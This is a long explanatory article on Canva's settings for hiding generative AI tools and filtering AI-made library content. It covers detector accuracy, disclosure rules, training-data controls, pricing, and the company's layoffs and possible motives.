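In a subscription agreement, Canva (2025) describes the library as material from Canva "and other content providers", separate from anything a customer uploads. Canva says it used AI to make a small part of the library, such as abstract backgrounds and illustrated graphics.

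Much of the rest comes from paid contributors. According to an unofficial copy of Canva's page for them, they include graphic designers, photographers, illustrators and verified teachers, all of whom have to apply. A template designer needs a portfolio of five to ten examples. Canva has paused applications from people who want to supply only elements, such as photos and icons. Other material comes from stock collections. Canva bought the free photo sites Pexels and Pixabay in 2019, so a Canva search can return pictures by people who never joined its own programme.

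Other companies' add-on apps don't add AI-made material to Canva's public library. Canva's *Assets*, a guide for developers, distinguishes public files, which appear in the Elements tab for most users, from private files, which appear in one user's Uploads tab. Apps can add only private files, so a picture someone generates in an add-on goes into that person's uploads, and no one else finds it in a library search.

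Template Remix is harder to classify as library content. In its April announcement, which Agile Brand Guide reproduced, Canva called the template library "truly infinite" because AI could now keep producing variations. A remix that AI makes on request isn't in the library beforehand, so a search filter may have nothing to exclude. The generative AI switch seems better suited to controlling it.

### Contributors may not submit AI-made work

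Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026) states that AI-generated content isn't permitted. Canva described this as a clarification of existing rules, and the new wording took effect on 14 January. If every contributor complied, the only AI-made items from Canva's own programme would be those Canva made itself, which it could list without having to detect them.

Canva is less absolute on its page for contributors. It encourages them to use AI for ideas and to save time, but refuses work generated "to the degree where you could not consider the final content wholly yours". An illustrator who asks a chatbot for harvest festival motifs and then draws them is clearly within the rules. Honest people could disagree about an illustrator who generates a pumpkin, traces it and changes the colours, and the filter would rely on that illustrator's own judgement.

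Canva reviews every submission and rejects "obvious" AI-made content, along with work that contributors can't prove is theirs. AI-made work that isn't obvious can still get through. A ban also discourages labelling, because contributors who label their work as AI-made would be admitting they broke the rules. *Managing AI-Generated Content*, from the comics marketplace DriveThruComics, instead describes a filter based on what publishers declare, with separate categories for handcrafted art, titles containing AI-generated content, and titles whose publisher hasn't chosen. Publishers can disclose that they used AI and keep selling there, and customers can see when a publisher has declared nothing.

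### What app developers have to declare

Canva does collect declarations from app developers. When an app uploads a file, it has to fill in a field called aiDisclosure with one of two values, "app_generated" or "none". The examples in the developer guide are unusually specific:

| The developer must disclose | No disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Generating a new image | Using existing items from a library |
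| Changing an image's style | Changing the colour of an object |
| Removing an object and putting new content in its place | Removing a background without replacing it |
| Extending an image at the edges | Upscaling |
| Changing a person's facial expression | Correcting red eyes |
| Combining several images | Adjusting brightness and contrast |

Canva applies a similar standard to its own tools, but it exempts Magic Grab from its AI marker, even though an outside app must disclose when it removes an object and fills the gap with new content.

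The field's history also shows that a declaration can be weak when nobody checks it. Canva made aiDisclosure compulsory in September 2024 with version 2 of its kit for app developers, according to its *Apps SDK v2 Upgrade guide*. For more than a year, however, uploads still worked if a developer left the field out or entered an invalid value. Canva's software began rejecting such uploads in mid-January 2026. In *Urgent*, a post on Canva's forum, a developer called liu complained that working apps had suddenly broken and asked Canva to treat a missing or invalid value as "none".

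Canva's staff said they had made the field compulsory so that AI-made content wouldn't go undisclosed because the field was left out. liu's apps included an AI image editor and an AI age filter, and several were sending the value "ai", which the field doesn't accept. Under the requested rule, Canva would have recorded their output as free of AI. Canva kept the requirement but temporarily stopped enforcing it for apps already released, while new versions still needed a correct value.

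Even a working check can confirm only that a developer chose one of the two permitted values, not that the value is accurate. Apps can't add to the shared library, so these declarations do little to help the AI content setting. They do show that Canva has a format for recording AI use and a fairly detailed idea of what counts as AI use.

### Reading the file or examining the picture

If a contributor doesn't declare that a file is AI-made, Canva could look at its metadata. Terms.law's *What Canva AI's Terms Actually Say* reports that Canva's terms forbid users to remove C2PA metadata, the signed record of a file's origin, from AI-made content. If a contributor generated a picture in Canva and submitted the downloaded file, that record would show that the picture was AI-made. Canva has the technical means to check submissions for the record, but whether it does is not public. The check would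 mostly catch careless people, because a screenshot of the picture doesn't contain the record.

The remaining method is automatic detection. Engineers train a neural network on large numbers of human-made and generated pictures until it can tell them apart by statistical traces, such as faint regular patterns that an image generator leaves in the fine detail. The network gives each new picture a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats a picture as AI-made. Lowering that threshold catches more AI-made pictures but also mislabels more human-made ones. A detector therefore has two error rates, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how often it mislabels human work, which is the error that matters to an illustrator.

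The traces are easily lost. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some of the fine detail to make the file smaller, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. A new generator may also leave traces the network wasn't trained to recognise. In Canva's library, a flat icon in three colours has very little fine detail to examine. A template is a collection of separate objects, and might combine an AI-made background with a headline and layout by a human designer. A detector can score the background, but someone at Canva has to decide whether the template as a whole counts as AI-made.

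Canva uses software to review contributors' work, and that software may detect AI-generated content, but this isn't certain. The January update to the contributor agreement mentions automated tools right after the ban on AI-generated content, but marketplaces also use such tools to find duplicates and copied work. The update also concerns what gets into the library, and the AI content setting might rely on something else.

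### How accurate are AI-image detectors?

Roca and colleagues at Microsoft compared people with software in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025). More than 12,500 people took an online quiz and made about 287,000 judgements on real and generated pictures. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. A detector that Microsoft was developing was right more than 95% of the time on both real and generated pictures. A reviewer applying Canva's rule about "obvious" AI content by eye would therefore probably miss a good deal, particularly in landscapes.

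Detectors, however, tend to perform better in laboratory tests than in ordinary use. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors and 10 general-purpose AI models on pictures altered in everyday ways. They shared some pictures several times on social media, where platforms compress and resize them, and redigitized others from a displayed or printed copy. Detectors that did well on clean files did worse on these. A contributor who wanted to disguise a generated picture could make the same changes in a few minutes.

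Neither test covered the clip art and decorative backgrounds that fill much of Canva's library. A slightly older study, *Organic or Diffused?* (2024), by Ha and colleagues, comes closer because it used artworks in seven styles and imitations from five generators. The best automated detector and a group of expert artists both did very well, but the detector was easier to mislead with deliberately altered pictures, while the experts more often mistook human art for AI. All three studies predate Canva Craft and the other generators of late 2026, and their results can't establish an error rate for Canva's filter. They do make it reasonable to assume that the filter will persistently misclassify a small share of both AI-made and human-made material.

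### A worked example

Small error rates can have large effects on a search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search for "snowy background" returns 2,000 items, 100 made by AI and 1,900 made by people. Of the AI-made items, 60 have a label in Canva's records. A detector catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones. A more cautious setting of the same detector catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

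| What Canva removes | AI-made items left | Share of the remaining results | Human-made items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 of 2,000 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Labelled items | 40 of 1,940 | 2.1% | 0 |
| Items the detector flags | 10 of 1,815 | 0.6% | 95 |
| Items the cautious detector flags | 30 of 1,911 | 1.6% | 19 |
| Labelled items, then items the detector flags | 4 of 1,809 | 0.2% | 95 |

Removing labelled items more than halves the AI share without removing human-made work, but it misses AI-made items that have no label. The detector reduces the AI share much further, but it removes 185 items, 90 AI-made and 95 human-made, so more than half of what it removes is work the user wanted to see.

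As AI-made material gets rarer, a larger share of the removals are mistakes. If AI had made only 20 of the 2,000 items, the same detector would remove 18 of them and 99 human-made ones, so about 85% of the removals would be mistakes. This matters because Canva describes its own AI-made material as a small part of the library. Canva already knows which items it made, so a detector is a poor way to find them.

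Canva will therefore probably rely first on its own records and use detection, if at all, as a supplement. The setting would then work well on backgrounds that Canva generated and less well on pictures that a contributor or an outside photographer made with AI and didn't declare. This is an inference from Canva's rules and from the arithmetic, but it would explain Collins's warning in TechRadar that some AI-made material "might still slip through".

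### Why "less" is easier to promise than "none"

To promise a library with no AI-made items, Canva would have to catch every one, including those that contributors have disguised. Lowering a detector's threshold would catch more of them, but each reduction would also remove more human work, which the setting is partly meant to make easier to find. Canva would also have to decide how to classify every mixed case, such as a drawing traced from a generated image or a template with a generated background.

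"Less" also allows Canva to move items down the results without removing them. Suppose a search engine scores each item for relevance, then reduces the score by the estimated percentage chance that AI made the item. An illustration with a relevance of 90 and an estimated chance of 10% would drop to 81 and might slip a few rows. A generated background with the same relevance and a chance of 95% would drop to 4.5 and practically disappear. A mistake about the illustration would make the artist's work less visible, but users could still find it.

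Press descriptions of the setting differ. IT之家 writes that it lowers the probability of seeing AI-generated images in a search, which could mean that Canva removes them or ranks them lower. Jornal 24 Horas describes a choice between seeing AI-made elements and templates and not seeing them, which is a stronger claim than the label on Canva's own setting. The weaker description is safer to rely on. Pinterest, which has a similar control, also promises fewer AI-made pictures rather than none.

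Seeing less AI-made material is probably enough for the choir's poster, but the setting can't guarantee that a design contains none. Someone who has to give a client that guarantee would do better to use photos and drawings whose makers they know.

### What could the filter do to contributors' income?

Canva's royalties depend on how much people use an item, not on sales of single downloads, according to *The Complete Canva Element Creators Guide* by PhotoKeyworder, a company that sells software to stock photographers. Contributors were worried about AI before the setting existed. When Canva launched Magic Studio in October 2023, amid artists' protests against image generators, it also committed $200 million in content and AI royalties to its creators (Philstar, 2023).

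The AI content setting could raise illustrators' income by removing competing items from searches. In the invented search, removing the 60 labelled items leaves 1,940 of the original 2,000. If users looked at all results equally, each remaining item would get about 3% more views. But the setting is off by default. If 4% of users turned it on, the gain over all searches would be roughly 0.1%, too little for an illustrator to notice in a monthly payment. Real users look mainly at the first rows, so the gain could be much larger in a search where AI-made items had crowded the top. The effect on income would also depend on whether Canva pays a fixed amount per use or divides a fixed sum among contributors, in which case a gain for one contributor would reduce what others receive.

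A wrongly flagged contributor faces the opposite effect, and it could extend beyond one month's royalties. Under its *Contributor Quality and Participation Standards*, Canva reviews contributors about every three months. It counts how much approved work each contributor adds and how often users see it (impressions), put it in a design (applies) and publish the result, then compares contributors with others in similar categories. Anyone who stays in the lowest group for two reviews in a row, about six months, may have their submissions limited or lose their place in the programme.

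Impressions depend on search results, so an illustrator whose smooth digital style a detector misclassifies as AI-generated could lose views, then uses, and then get a poor quality rating without breaking any rule. If all users searched equally often, having 4% of them turn the setting on would cut the illustrator's impressions by at most about 4%. That is unlikely to cause a poor rating for someone who was doing reasonably well, but it might for someone already near the bottom. The users who turn the setting on may also be the most inclined to choose an illustrator's work, so royalties could fall by more than views.

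Canva has some safeguards. A person confirms every decision about a contributor's account, reviews are based on trends rather than single items, and contributors can ask for another review. These safeguards help only if the reviewer can tell whether views fell because of a filter or because people weren't interested. Canva could make that possible by showing contributors when it has classified an item as AI-made and letting them correct mistakes by sending proof, such as layered working files. It already expects contributors to be able to prove that their submissions are their own.

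## Does turning off the tools change data use, prices or shared work?

Turning off generative AI doesn't stop Canva from using a person's activity to improve its AI, and it doesn't make a subscription cheaper. It probably also doesn't keep AI-made material out of a design that several people edit. Canva's documentation is fairly clear about data and prices, but it mostly doesn't explain what happens with shared designs, connected apps and Affinity, Canva's professional design software.

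### Using AI and supplying data for it

When the choir's designer asks Magic Write for a line of text, Canva processes her request and may use another company's model to answer it. Under Canva's terms, anyone who uses its AI products consents to the transfer of personal data in their requests to third parties, including OpenAI in the United States. The University of Edinburgh's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, a guide for staff who make open teaching materials, quotes these terms.

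Training is a different use of data, in which engineers collect examples of people's designs or behaviour and use them to adjust a model so that it works better for everyone. The designer could supply such examples without opening an AI tool, just by choosing fonts and dragging in photos.

Hiding Magic Write stops a user from sending it requests, but it has no documented effect on AI training. Canva tells administrators that enabling AI permissions doesn't allow AI to train on a team's or school's content, and that Privacy Settings control training. That guidance concerns the older administrator controls, but the personal switch is very likely separate from training too, since Canva also keeps its privacy controls for individuals on a different page.

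People who hide every generative tool still use other features that Canva improves with customer data. In the conference talk *Enterprise-Scale Privacy for AI*, Ward (2025), the head of Canva's privacy engineering team, explained that even Background Remover and template search need data that represents Canva's users. His team built a system that applies users' consent choices to more than 100 models.

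### Two privacy controls and their defaults

Individual accounts have two controls over AI training, according to The Phoblographer, a photography site. One covers general usage data, such as which buttons a person clicks and which colours and fonts they combine, but not private design content. Canva may occasionally share this usage data with partner companies. The other control covers the person's own designs and uploads.

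The General usage setting is on by default. According to its label, as quoted by the University of Edinburgh, users' activity contributes to better AI features "unless you turn this off".

Sources disagree about whether the control for training on content is on by default. The Phoblographer cites Canva terms that allow training on content only if the user agrees, so the control should be off by default. BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?*, a summary of the company's data practices, reports that both controls are on by default for Free and Pro accounts. Canva's own terms are better evidence than an outside summary, but users can check the control in their own accounts.

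Organisation accounts have stricter rules. BAA Atlas reports that Canva doesn't use content from Teams, Business, Enterprise or Education accounts to improve its AI features, and that members can't turn the controls on. This fits Canva's *Manage your privacy preferences*, which says a lock icon marks preferences a person can't change because their team is managed or because of their account type.

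A Free or Pro user who wants the tools hidden and the data use stopped has to visit two pages:

1. Open the profile menu, select Settings and then Permissions, and turn off "Enable generative AI features".
2. Return to the profile menu, select "Your account" and then "Privacy controls".
3. Turn off both the permission for general usage and the permission for content.

Older guides call the second page "Privacy Settings". The AI content setting, also under "Your account", has no documented effect on training.

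Opting out takes effect from that point on. Canva's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 25 August, lets people withdraw consent, but this doesn't affect the lawfulness of what Canva did with their data before. The August update deleted a general statement that users could ask to access, correct or delete their data, though the policy still describes similar rights for people in Europe and some US states. Canva now takes these requests through an online form instead of by email, so it makes sense to keep a screenshot of any request.

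Users can't test whether a design has entered a training set. They can only check the two controls and ask Canva through the form. Canva AI 2.0 also builds an "About Me" page from a user's design history, and Canva hasn't explained what happens to that page once the user hides the assistant. It may be easier to review the page before turning the tools off.

### What happens to the price and the AI allowance?

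The two settings cost nothing extra, and Canva has announced no discount for using them. Canva's *Plans and pricing* listed these prices on 12 November 2026, shortly before Canva announced the settings:

| Plan | Price per year, before tax | AI allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Free | US$0 | Limited |
| Pro | US$144 | 10 times Free |
| Business | US$250 per person | 20 times Free |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | 20 times Free |

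An early December copy of Canva's *Understanding your AI usage* still lists an AI allowance for every plan and mentions no reduction for people who hide the tools. It also lists a Pro Lite plan with the same limited allowance as Free. This looks like the closest thing to a paid plan with less AI, but the general pricing page doesn't list its price.

On the main paid plans, the allowance covers only some of the tools the switch hides. Conversations with Canva AI use it, and long or complicated tasks use more of it, so working with a 40-slide presentation uses more than working with five slides. Magic Write and Magic Edit don't use it, although Canva applies fair use limits to them. The allowance resets every month, and Canva's help pages list no refund or credit for the unused part.

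A Pro subscriber who hides the tools therefore pays the same US$144 and leaves much of the allowance unused. She still gets Background Remover, 100 GB of storage and a library of more than 141 million photos, graphics, videos and audio tracks, compared with 5 GB and 4.7 million items on the Free plan. If she subscribed mainly for the AI, she could save money by moving to Free instead.

AI Pass is an exception because it is a separate monthly purchase. It provides 40 times the Pro allowance, and subscribers can drop it and keep Pro. Nothing in Canva's documentation indicates that the switch cancels AI Pass, so anyone who no longer wants it should cancel it themselves. The Billing page in Settings shows the current plan, its price and how much of the allowance the account has used.

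### The 2024 price rise

People complained about paying for unwanted AI before Canva introduced the switch. In September 2024, *Canva says its new AI features justify raising subscription prices by 300%* (Lake, 2024) reported that some American Canva Teams customers would pay US$500 a year, up from US$119.99, with the first year discounted to US$300. The new rate was US$100 per person with a minimum of three people, so US$500 covers a team of five. A Canva spokesperson attributed the increase to four years of improvements, including collaboration, brand management and investment in Magic Studio.

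Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, objected that Canva would charge more for AI features the subscription already included, without adding anything new. Chris Kernaghan, a designer quoted by Lake, feared that the price rise would price out the small teams that had recommended Canva to others. Another customer, the head of a jewellery company, thought the AI features had made the cost worthwhile so far.

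Canva partly reversed the price rise on 10 October, according to PetaPixel's *After Unpopular Price Increase, Canva Walks Back Part of Its Plan* (2024). Existing Teams customers could keep their original price for their current team, but new customers still had to pay the higher one. Canva conceded that the change "may have felt too sudden for some", in a statement reproduced in Australian Photography's *Canva walks back (some) price increases*. Canva has since stopped selling Teams to new customers and offers them Business instead.

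Pro, the paid plan that now has the switch, was not part of that rise. It cost US$120 a year in 2024, and Sacra listed it at US$119 earlier in 2026. The November price of US$144 is about 20% higher. Canva doesn't attribute the increase to AI on its pricing page, so it would be wrong to treat the extra US$24 as an AI charge.

### Should people who hide the tools pay less?

People who hide the tools still pay for AI, even though a setting now records their choice. The usual reply is that any bundle works this way. A subscriber who never edits video helps pay for the video editor, and someone who generates all their pictures helps pay for stock photos they never open.

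A discount for subscribers who don't use generative AI could raise the price for those who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Canva has 100 Pro subscribers, 60 of them use generative AI, and running it costs US$30 a year for each of those 60. The total is US$1,800 a year, or US$18 each if all 100 share it. If Canva charged only the 60 who use AI, they would each pay US$12 more a year and the other 40 would each save US$18.

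The reply is strongest for development costs. Canva spends that money whether or not a subscriber hides the tools, and excusing 40 people from contributing would raise the bill for the rest. The reply is weaker for running costs, which fall when someone stops generating pictures. Canva already measures AI use and charges heavy users for more, so it could offer a cheaper plan with no AI allowance. It hasn't published the figures that would show whether enough people would choose such a plan to justify offering it.

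### Can a collaborator add AI-made content?

Canva hasn't documented how the personal switch affects a design that several people edit. Because the setting applies to one person's account, a collaborator who has the tools on can probably generate a background or a paragraph in a design whose owner has them off. The result would be an ordinary object on the page, and Canva doesn't say that the owner's switch would remove it.

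If the personal switch follows the rule that Canva applies to existing designs under the administrator controls, a collaborator's use of Magic Write might make the tool reappear for the owner in that one design. Two people can check both points in a few minutes:

1. The owner turns off generative AI, creates a new design and shares it with permission to edit.
2. The collaborator, with the tools on, uses Magic Write to add a sentence and generates a picture.
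3. The owner reopens the design, looks for the new material and checks whether Magic Write has appeared in the editor.

If the collaborator can't find the tools, they can open one of their own designs to check whether their plan and account normally offer them.

Even if Canva blocked generation in the shared design, a collaborator could make a picture elsewhere and upload it. An owner who needs a poster without AI-made material has to get everyone who can edit it to agree to that, or limit them to commenting. Otherwise the owner may download a poster with an AI marker in its metadata, even if the owner generated nothing.

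A collaborator can include a shared design in a request to Canva AI, probably even if the owner has turned off the AI tools. Ward describes models that respect users' consent but doesn't settle whose consent counts when two people with different preferences edit the same design. It is safest for both of them to turn off training on content.

### Connected apps and AI assistants

Canva's Apps Marketplace includes add-ons from other companies, and some of these add-ons generate pictures or text. Canva doesn't count their output against its AI allowance, but their developers may set their own limits and charge for subscriptions. Administrators control apps separately from Magic and AI features, so the personal switch may well leave other companies' generators available. A user can check by turning generative AI off, searching the apps for an image generator and trying to open it. The "Created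 by" line in the app's menu shows whether Canva or another company made it.

When someone uses an app in a design, Canva may receive data from the app and disclose data to it, according to a July copy of Canva's *Privacy Policy* (2026). What the app's developer does with that data depends on the developer's terms, so turning off Canva's own tools does not guarantee how the developer will handle it.

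People can also use Canva from outside by linking their account to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot and asking it to make a Canva design. In ChatGPT and Claude, generating designs and images this way uses the same AI allowance as in Canva itself. Canva's *Usage policy* forbids developers of such connections from training external AI models on Canva data, prompts or outputs. This rule doesn't restrict Canva's own training.

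Canva doesn't document whether the switch blocks requests from a connected assistant. To test this, a user can turn the switch off, ask the assistant for a simple design and see whether it appears in Canva. Comparing the AI usage figure on the Billing page before and after would show whether the request used any of the allowance. Anyone who wants to be sure the requests are blocked without testing can disconnect the assistant.

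### Canva's AI tools inside Affinity

Affinity is a separate program for photo editing, illustration and page layout, and every Canva plan includes access to it. Its premium AI tools can fill or extend part of a picture and generate new images and vector drawings. These tools use the same AI allowance and require a paid Canva plan, so someone with a Free account doesn't have them whether the switch is on or off.

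Canva describes the switch as working across its platform but doesn't document whether that includes Affinity for Pro subscribers. In schools, only teachers and administrators can use Affinity's AI tools, and Canva promises to give administrators more ways to turn AI access on or off for students "in the future". This suggests that control over AI was less developed in Affinity than in Canva itself. A Pro subscriber can check whether the switch covers Affinity by turning it off, restarting Affinity, signing in again and trying Generative Fill on an unimportant picture.

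Affinity has a firmer rule on training than Canva's individual plans do. It states in a notice to users that it doesn't use their Affinity content to train AI features. That applies to work in Affinity, so a subscriber who uploads an Affinity illustration to Canva should still check the content permission in Canva's privacy controls.

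## Why did Canva add the switch, and how strong is the demand?

Canva says it added the switch because users asked for it. According to לנגרמן, some creators wanted to design on their own or limit how much AI does in their work. Collins also presents the settings as Canva listening to its users. That is believable, since people had complained publicly about the AI tools, but neither account gives the number of requests. The timing suggests that Canva may have had other reasons too. It announced the settings just over two weeks after its first company-wide job cuts and less than three weeks before it relaunched its AI assistant.

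### What 38 billion uses can show

Canva also said that people had used its AI tools more than 38 billion times. The figure was 16 billion in 2025, according to City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate*, so more than half of all uses came after that. This growth is good evidence that many people find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how many.

Suppose 1,000 people have accounts. In one month, 50 of them use AI 100 times each, 150 try it twice and 800 don't use it. The total is 5,300 uses, or more than five per account, although four in five people used no AI. If the 50 heavy users double their use the next month, the total rises to 10,300 with no new users.

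Failed attempts presumably count as uses too, so someone who rejects four posters before accepting the fifth would add five uses rather than one. Canva's Cliff Obrecht has described people "prompting and re-prompting to get an asset".

The total may also include tools that the switch leaves on. City AM mentions one-click background removal when describing the tools behind the 16 billion uses. If Canva counted the same way in November, a shop owner who dislikes generative AI but removes the backgrounds from product photos every day would have added hundreds of uses to the total.

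A count of people is more useful. CFi.CN's *Canva推出AI助手Cora 成本骤降90%应对增长放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief from 9 December, reports Canva's statement that more than 80 million people have used its AI features, including two-thirds of paying users. Combining these figures with Canva's user numbers for April gives a rough breakdown:

| Group | Monthly users in April | Have used Canva's AI | Share |
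|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | 31 million | About 21 million | About 67% |
| Free | 234 million | About 59 million | About 25% |
| All | 265 million | About 80 million | About 30% |

The shares for free users and for all users are probably a little too high, because the 80 million may include people who have since left Canva. About 10 million paying users seem never to have used the AI features, though not necessarily because they object to them; some may not have needed them. The two-thirds of paying users who have used the features would include any subscriber who tried Magic Write once and hated it.

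Dividing 38 billion uses by 80 million people gives an average of 475 uses each, which is high. Either a small group uses the tools very heavily, or the two figures cover different sets of tools.

### Complaints from designers and criticism over jobs

Canva's use of AI drew criticism well before it added the switch, and some of that criticism concerned its own staff. In 2025 Canva cut 10 to 12 technical writers, months after urging employees to use generative AI. It said engineers could now use AI to write and maintain documentation. Duncan Clark, who leads Canva's European operations, told City AM that this was "not about AI replacing people". He also pointed out that people who make templates for Canva can choose whether to let it train AI on their work. The cuts were small, but they gave critics a concrete case at a company that presents itself as being on the side of creative people.

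Advertising agencies had a similar worry in October 2025, when Canva launched its design model and a set of marketing tools. Mediaweek's *Canva’s new AI suite sparks agency jitters* reported concern about what such powerful tools would do to creative jobs. Kristine Segrist, Canva's head of consumer marketing, replied that people remain central to creative work.

Other complaints were about using the product. In a LinkedIn thread relayed by CHILI publish, a marketer asked Canva to stop moving things around, because simple tasks now took too long when she had to look for the shapes. A design teacher wrote that she had to hunt for features alongside her students because Canva's tutorial videos were out of date. Another person called the AI features "invasive and unhelpful".

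CHILI publish sells competing software and uses the thread to advertise it, so this is weak evidence of how common such views are. The original complaint was also about the layout. Hiding the generative tools would remove some buttons from the marketer's screen, but it wouldn't move the shapes back to where she used to find them.

While these complaints circulated, Canva was emphasising AI more strongly. *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (The News International, July 2026) reported that Cameron Adams, Canva's cofounder and chief product officer, now described Canva as an AI company that happens to do design. This could confirm the view of designers who already felt that AI was crowding out the product they had signed up for.

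Then, on 3 November, Canva told staff that 1,271 people, or 22% of the workforce, would lose their jobs, change roles or relocate. Chief executive Melanie Perkins called it "the hardest moment in our 13-year history", according to The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* that those who left received six months' pay, their MacBooks and grants of US$10,000.

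Accounts of why Canva cut jobs differ. The Information's headline, *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*, links the cuts to AI, while Obrecht blames sprawl and says Canva wanted to return to small teams. Perkins mentioned changes in AI and the wider software industry, but also said the company had to become simpler after its growth slowed for the first time in ten years. It would be wrong to conclude that AI had replaced 1,271 people, but the cuts made this an awkward month to promote more automation.

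### Why Canva slowed its AI rollout

Canva had already slowed the release of its AI assistant by then. Adams discussed the decision in an interview published on 17 September, *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026). Adams advised other brands to look beyond the hype around the biggest AI models. The other two cofounders' statements about costs help explain what that means in practice.

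Each AI request uses computing power that Canva has to pay for, which the industry calls the cost of inference. An ordinary edit, such as moving a headline on a poster, costs the company almost nothing. Canva's large number of free users adds to the inference bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 234 million free users ran 20 AI tasks a month at 2 cents a task. Canva would spend about $94 million a month, or $1.1 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $4 billion. At a tenth of the price per task, it would spend about $110 million a year.

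Canva knew about this problem before it launched Canva AI 2.0. In April, Obrecht told Gordon that the company had so many users that it had to own its models and the infrastructure that serves them. Canva said at the time that its AI services were 30 times cheaper than comparable models from the leading AI companies.

In August, Perkins told Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act*, that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations and that Canva had to reduce the cost of completing an AI task before a broad release. People were creating three times as many designs with the new version as with the old one. Canva therefore slowed the release while it rebuilt the underlying system, and reduced its forecast for annual revenue growth from 30% to 20%. Bratton explained in *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* that the delay affected revenue because Canva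 had expected the release to bring in paying subscribers.

Much of the cost came from models that Canva bought from other companies. Obrecht said that giving everyone the April product would have hurt the business more than it helped (Faisal, 2026, *Canva Launches Cora, an 'Anti-Slop' AI Agent*). Its replacement, Cora, runs largely on Canva's own models. Adams's advice therefore probably means that a company can use smaller models built for a specific job instead of paying for the most famous ones.

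Obrecht gave a less flattering explanation when Cora launched on 8 December. "The product quality just wasn't there," he told Gordon (2026) in *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI*. Free users had raised costs, but too few of them went on to pay. Canva would probably have accepted the expense if the product had been excellent and people had used it constantly, but they weren't using it enough.

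Perkins described too much demand in August, while Obrecht described too little in December. Both statements can be true if many people tried the assistant, especially on free accounts, but few found it good enough to pay for. Heavy use therefore doesn't show whether people want a product. Neither said that Canva slowed down because users disliked AI. The slower release is good evidence of a cost problem and fair evidence of a quality problem, but not of demand for an off switch.

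### Could Canva have had other motives?

The possible reasons below are inferences from Canva's situation and from how the settings work. Canva has not given any of them itself, and several could be true at once.

The most convincing explanation is that Canva wants to keep professional designers, for whom it competes with Adobe through Affinity. In September, Coggan (2026) reported an update with more than 100 new features in *Massive Canva update aims to "automate the tedious, keep the craft"*. The slogan in the headline matches the way the switch separates editing from creating.

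Canva also needs designers to supply templates. Cora shows users human-made templates when they start a design, and if a user picks one, Canva pays the designer from its existing fund for creators. A setting that makes human work easier to find is a way to keep these designers on good terms with Canva.

However, most of Canva's users are not designers, and a professional who works mainly in Affinity may rarely see the tools that the switch hides. Figures showing that designers were leaving because of AI, or that those who use the switch stay longer, would support this motive. If Canva extended the switch to Affinity, that would be further, publicly visible evidence.

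Canva's serious problem with computing costs is a weak explanation for the switch. The switch would save little, because the people most likely to turn AI off are those who use it least. If 4% of users turned it off and had been generating a quarter as much as the average user, the cost would fall by 1%. Rebuilding the system reduced the cost per task by nearly 90% between April and August, according to Perkins.

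If Canva had mainly wanted to save money, it would also have turned the tools off by default, at least for free users, or put the switch somewhere more obvious than a Permissions page. It did neither, and in December Obrecht promised to be "very generous" with AI on Canva's free and subscription plans. Saving money could still have been a minor benefit. Internal forecasts of the savings would confirm that it was a motive, as would a later decision to turn the tools off by default for free users.

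Demand from organisations with rules against AI is a weaker explanation for these settings, because companies and schools already had administrator controls. If Canva had been responding mainly to such organisations, it would probably have given their administrators a filter for AI-made library material, which they still lack.

The settings do help people who work for such organisations from a personal account. A freelance designer on the Pro plan whose client forbids generative AI can now avoid opening Magic Edit by mistake. Canva's assurance that Background Remover adds no AI marker to a file would also matter to that designer, because the client might check. This motive would seem much more likely with evidence such as guidance from Canva on meeting a client's or competition's rules, or requests that mention such rules.

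Of the possible motives, publicity seems to fit the timing best. The switch was good news for creative people soon after the job cuts. It also helped prepare for the promotion of Cora, in which Obrecht called Canva "the anti-slop machine", slop being a common insult for careless AI-made material. Canva also needed a better story for investors, because it hopes to sell shares to the public and its early backers Blackbird and Airtree have lowered their valuation of it to $34.9 billion, from $42 billion in a 2025 share sale.

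Canva may have started building the settings long before November, though, so the timing could be misleading. In a help page from 9 September, it told users that Canva AI couldn't be fully turned off, but didn't say whether it planned to change that. Planning documents could settle the question by showing when work began. If it began in the spring, the announcement was probably just well timed, but if it began after the growth forecast fell in August, Canva's reputation was more likely part of the reason.

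Cora suggests another possible reason. Canva was about to put a single assistant across all its products, which was likely to annoy people who weren't interested in it. With the switch already available, Canva could promote the assistant to everyone and direct anyone who complained to a setting. On this reading, the switch is part of Canva's plan to expand AI, and Canva could offer it without changing its mind about AI.

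### Disliking AI and wanting a switch

Polls about AI in general are relevant background, but they don't directly measure demand for the switch. The interviewer in *Canva’s CEO on its big pivot to AI enterprise software* said that "poll after poll" shows that people really don't like AI, and mentioned fears about lost jobs and a flood of slop. Someone with those fears can still use AI to write a caption.

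At least three attitudes matter here, and each would need its own survey question. The questions below are examples:

| Attitude | Question that would measure it | Where Canva meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Disliking AI-made images | Would you rather use a picture made by a person? | AI content setting |
| Not wanting AI tools | Would you hide the AI tools in your design software? | Generative AI switch |
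| Wanting a choice | Should people be able to hide these tools? | Both settings, even if the person changes neither |

The answers could differ widely. An illustrator who refuses to put AI-made pictures in a design may still let Magic Write shorten a paragraph. A marketer who generates pictures every day may think that colleagues should be free to hide the tools. The last question would probably get the most support, because agreeing commits the person to nothing. A company that quoted that result as demand for its off switch would overstate how many people intend to use it.

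The choice of people to survey matters as much as the wording of the questions. A survey of the general public includes many people who never make designs, while a survey of professional illustrators leaves out the teachers, shop owners and club secretaries who make up much of Canva's audience. The best sample would be a random selection of Canva's Free and Pro users, with separate results for people who design for a living. Canva is best placed to run this survey and could also ask people why they changed a setting.

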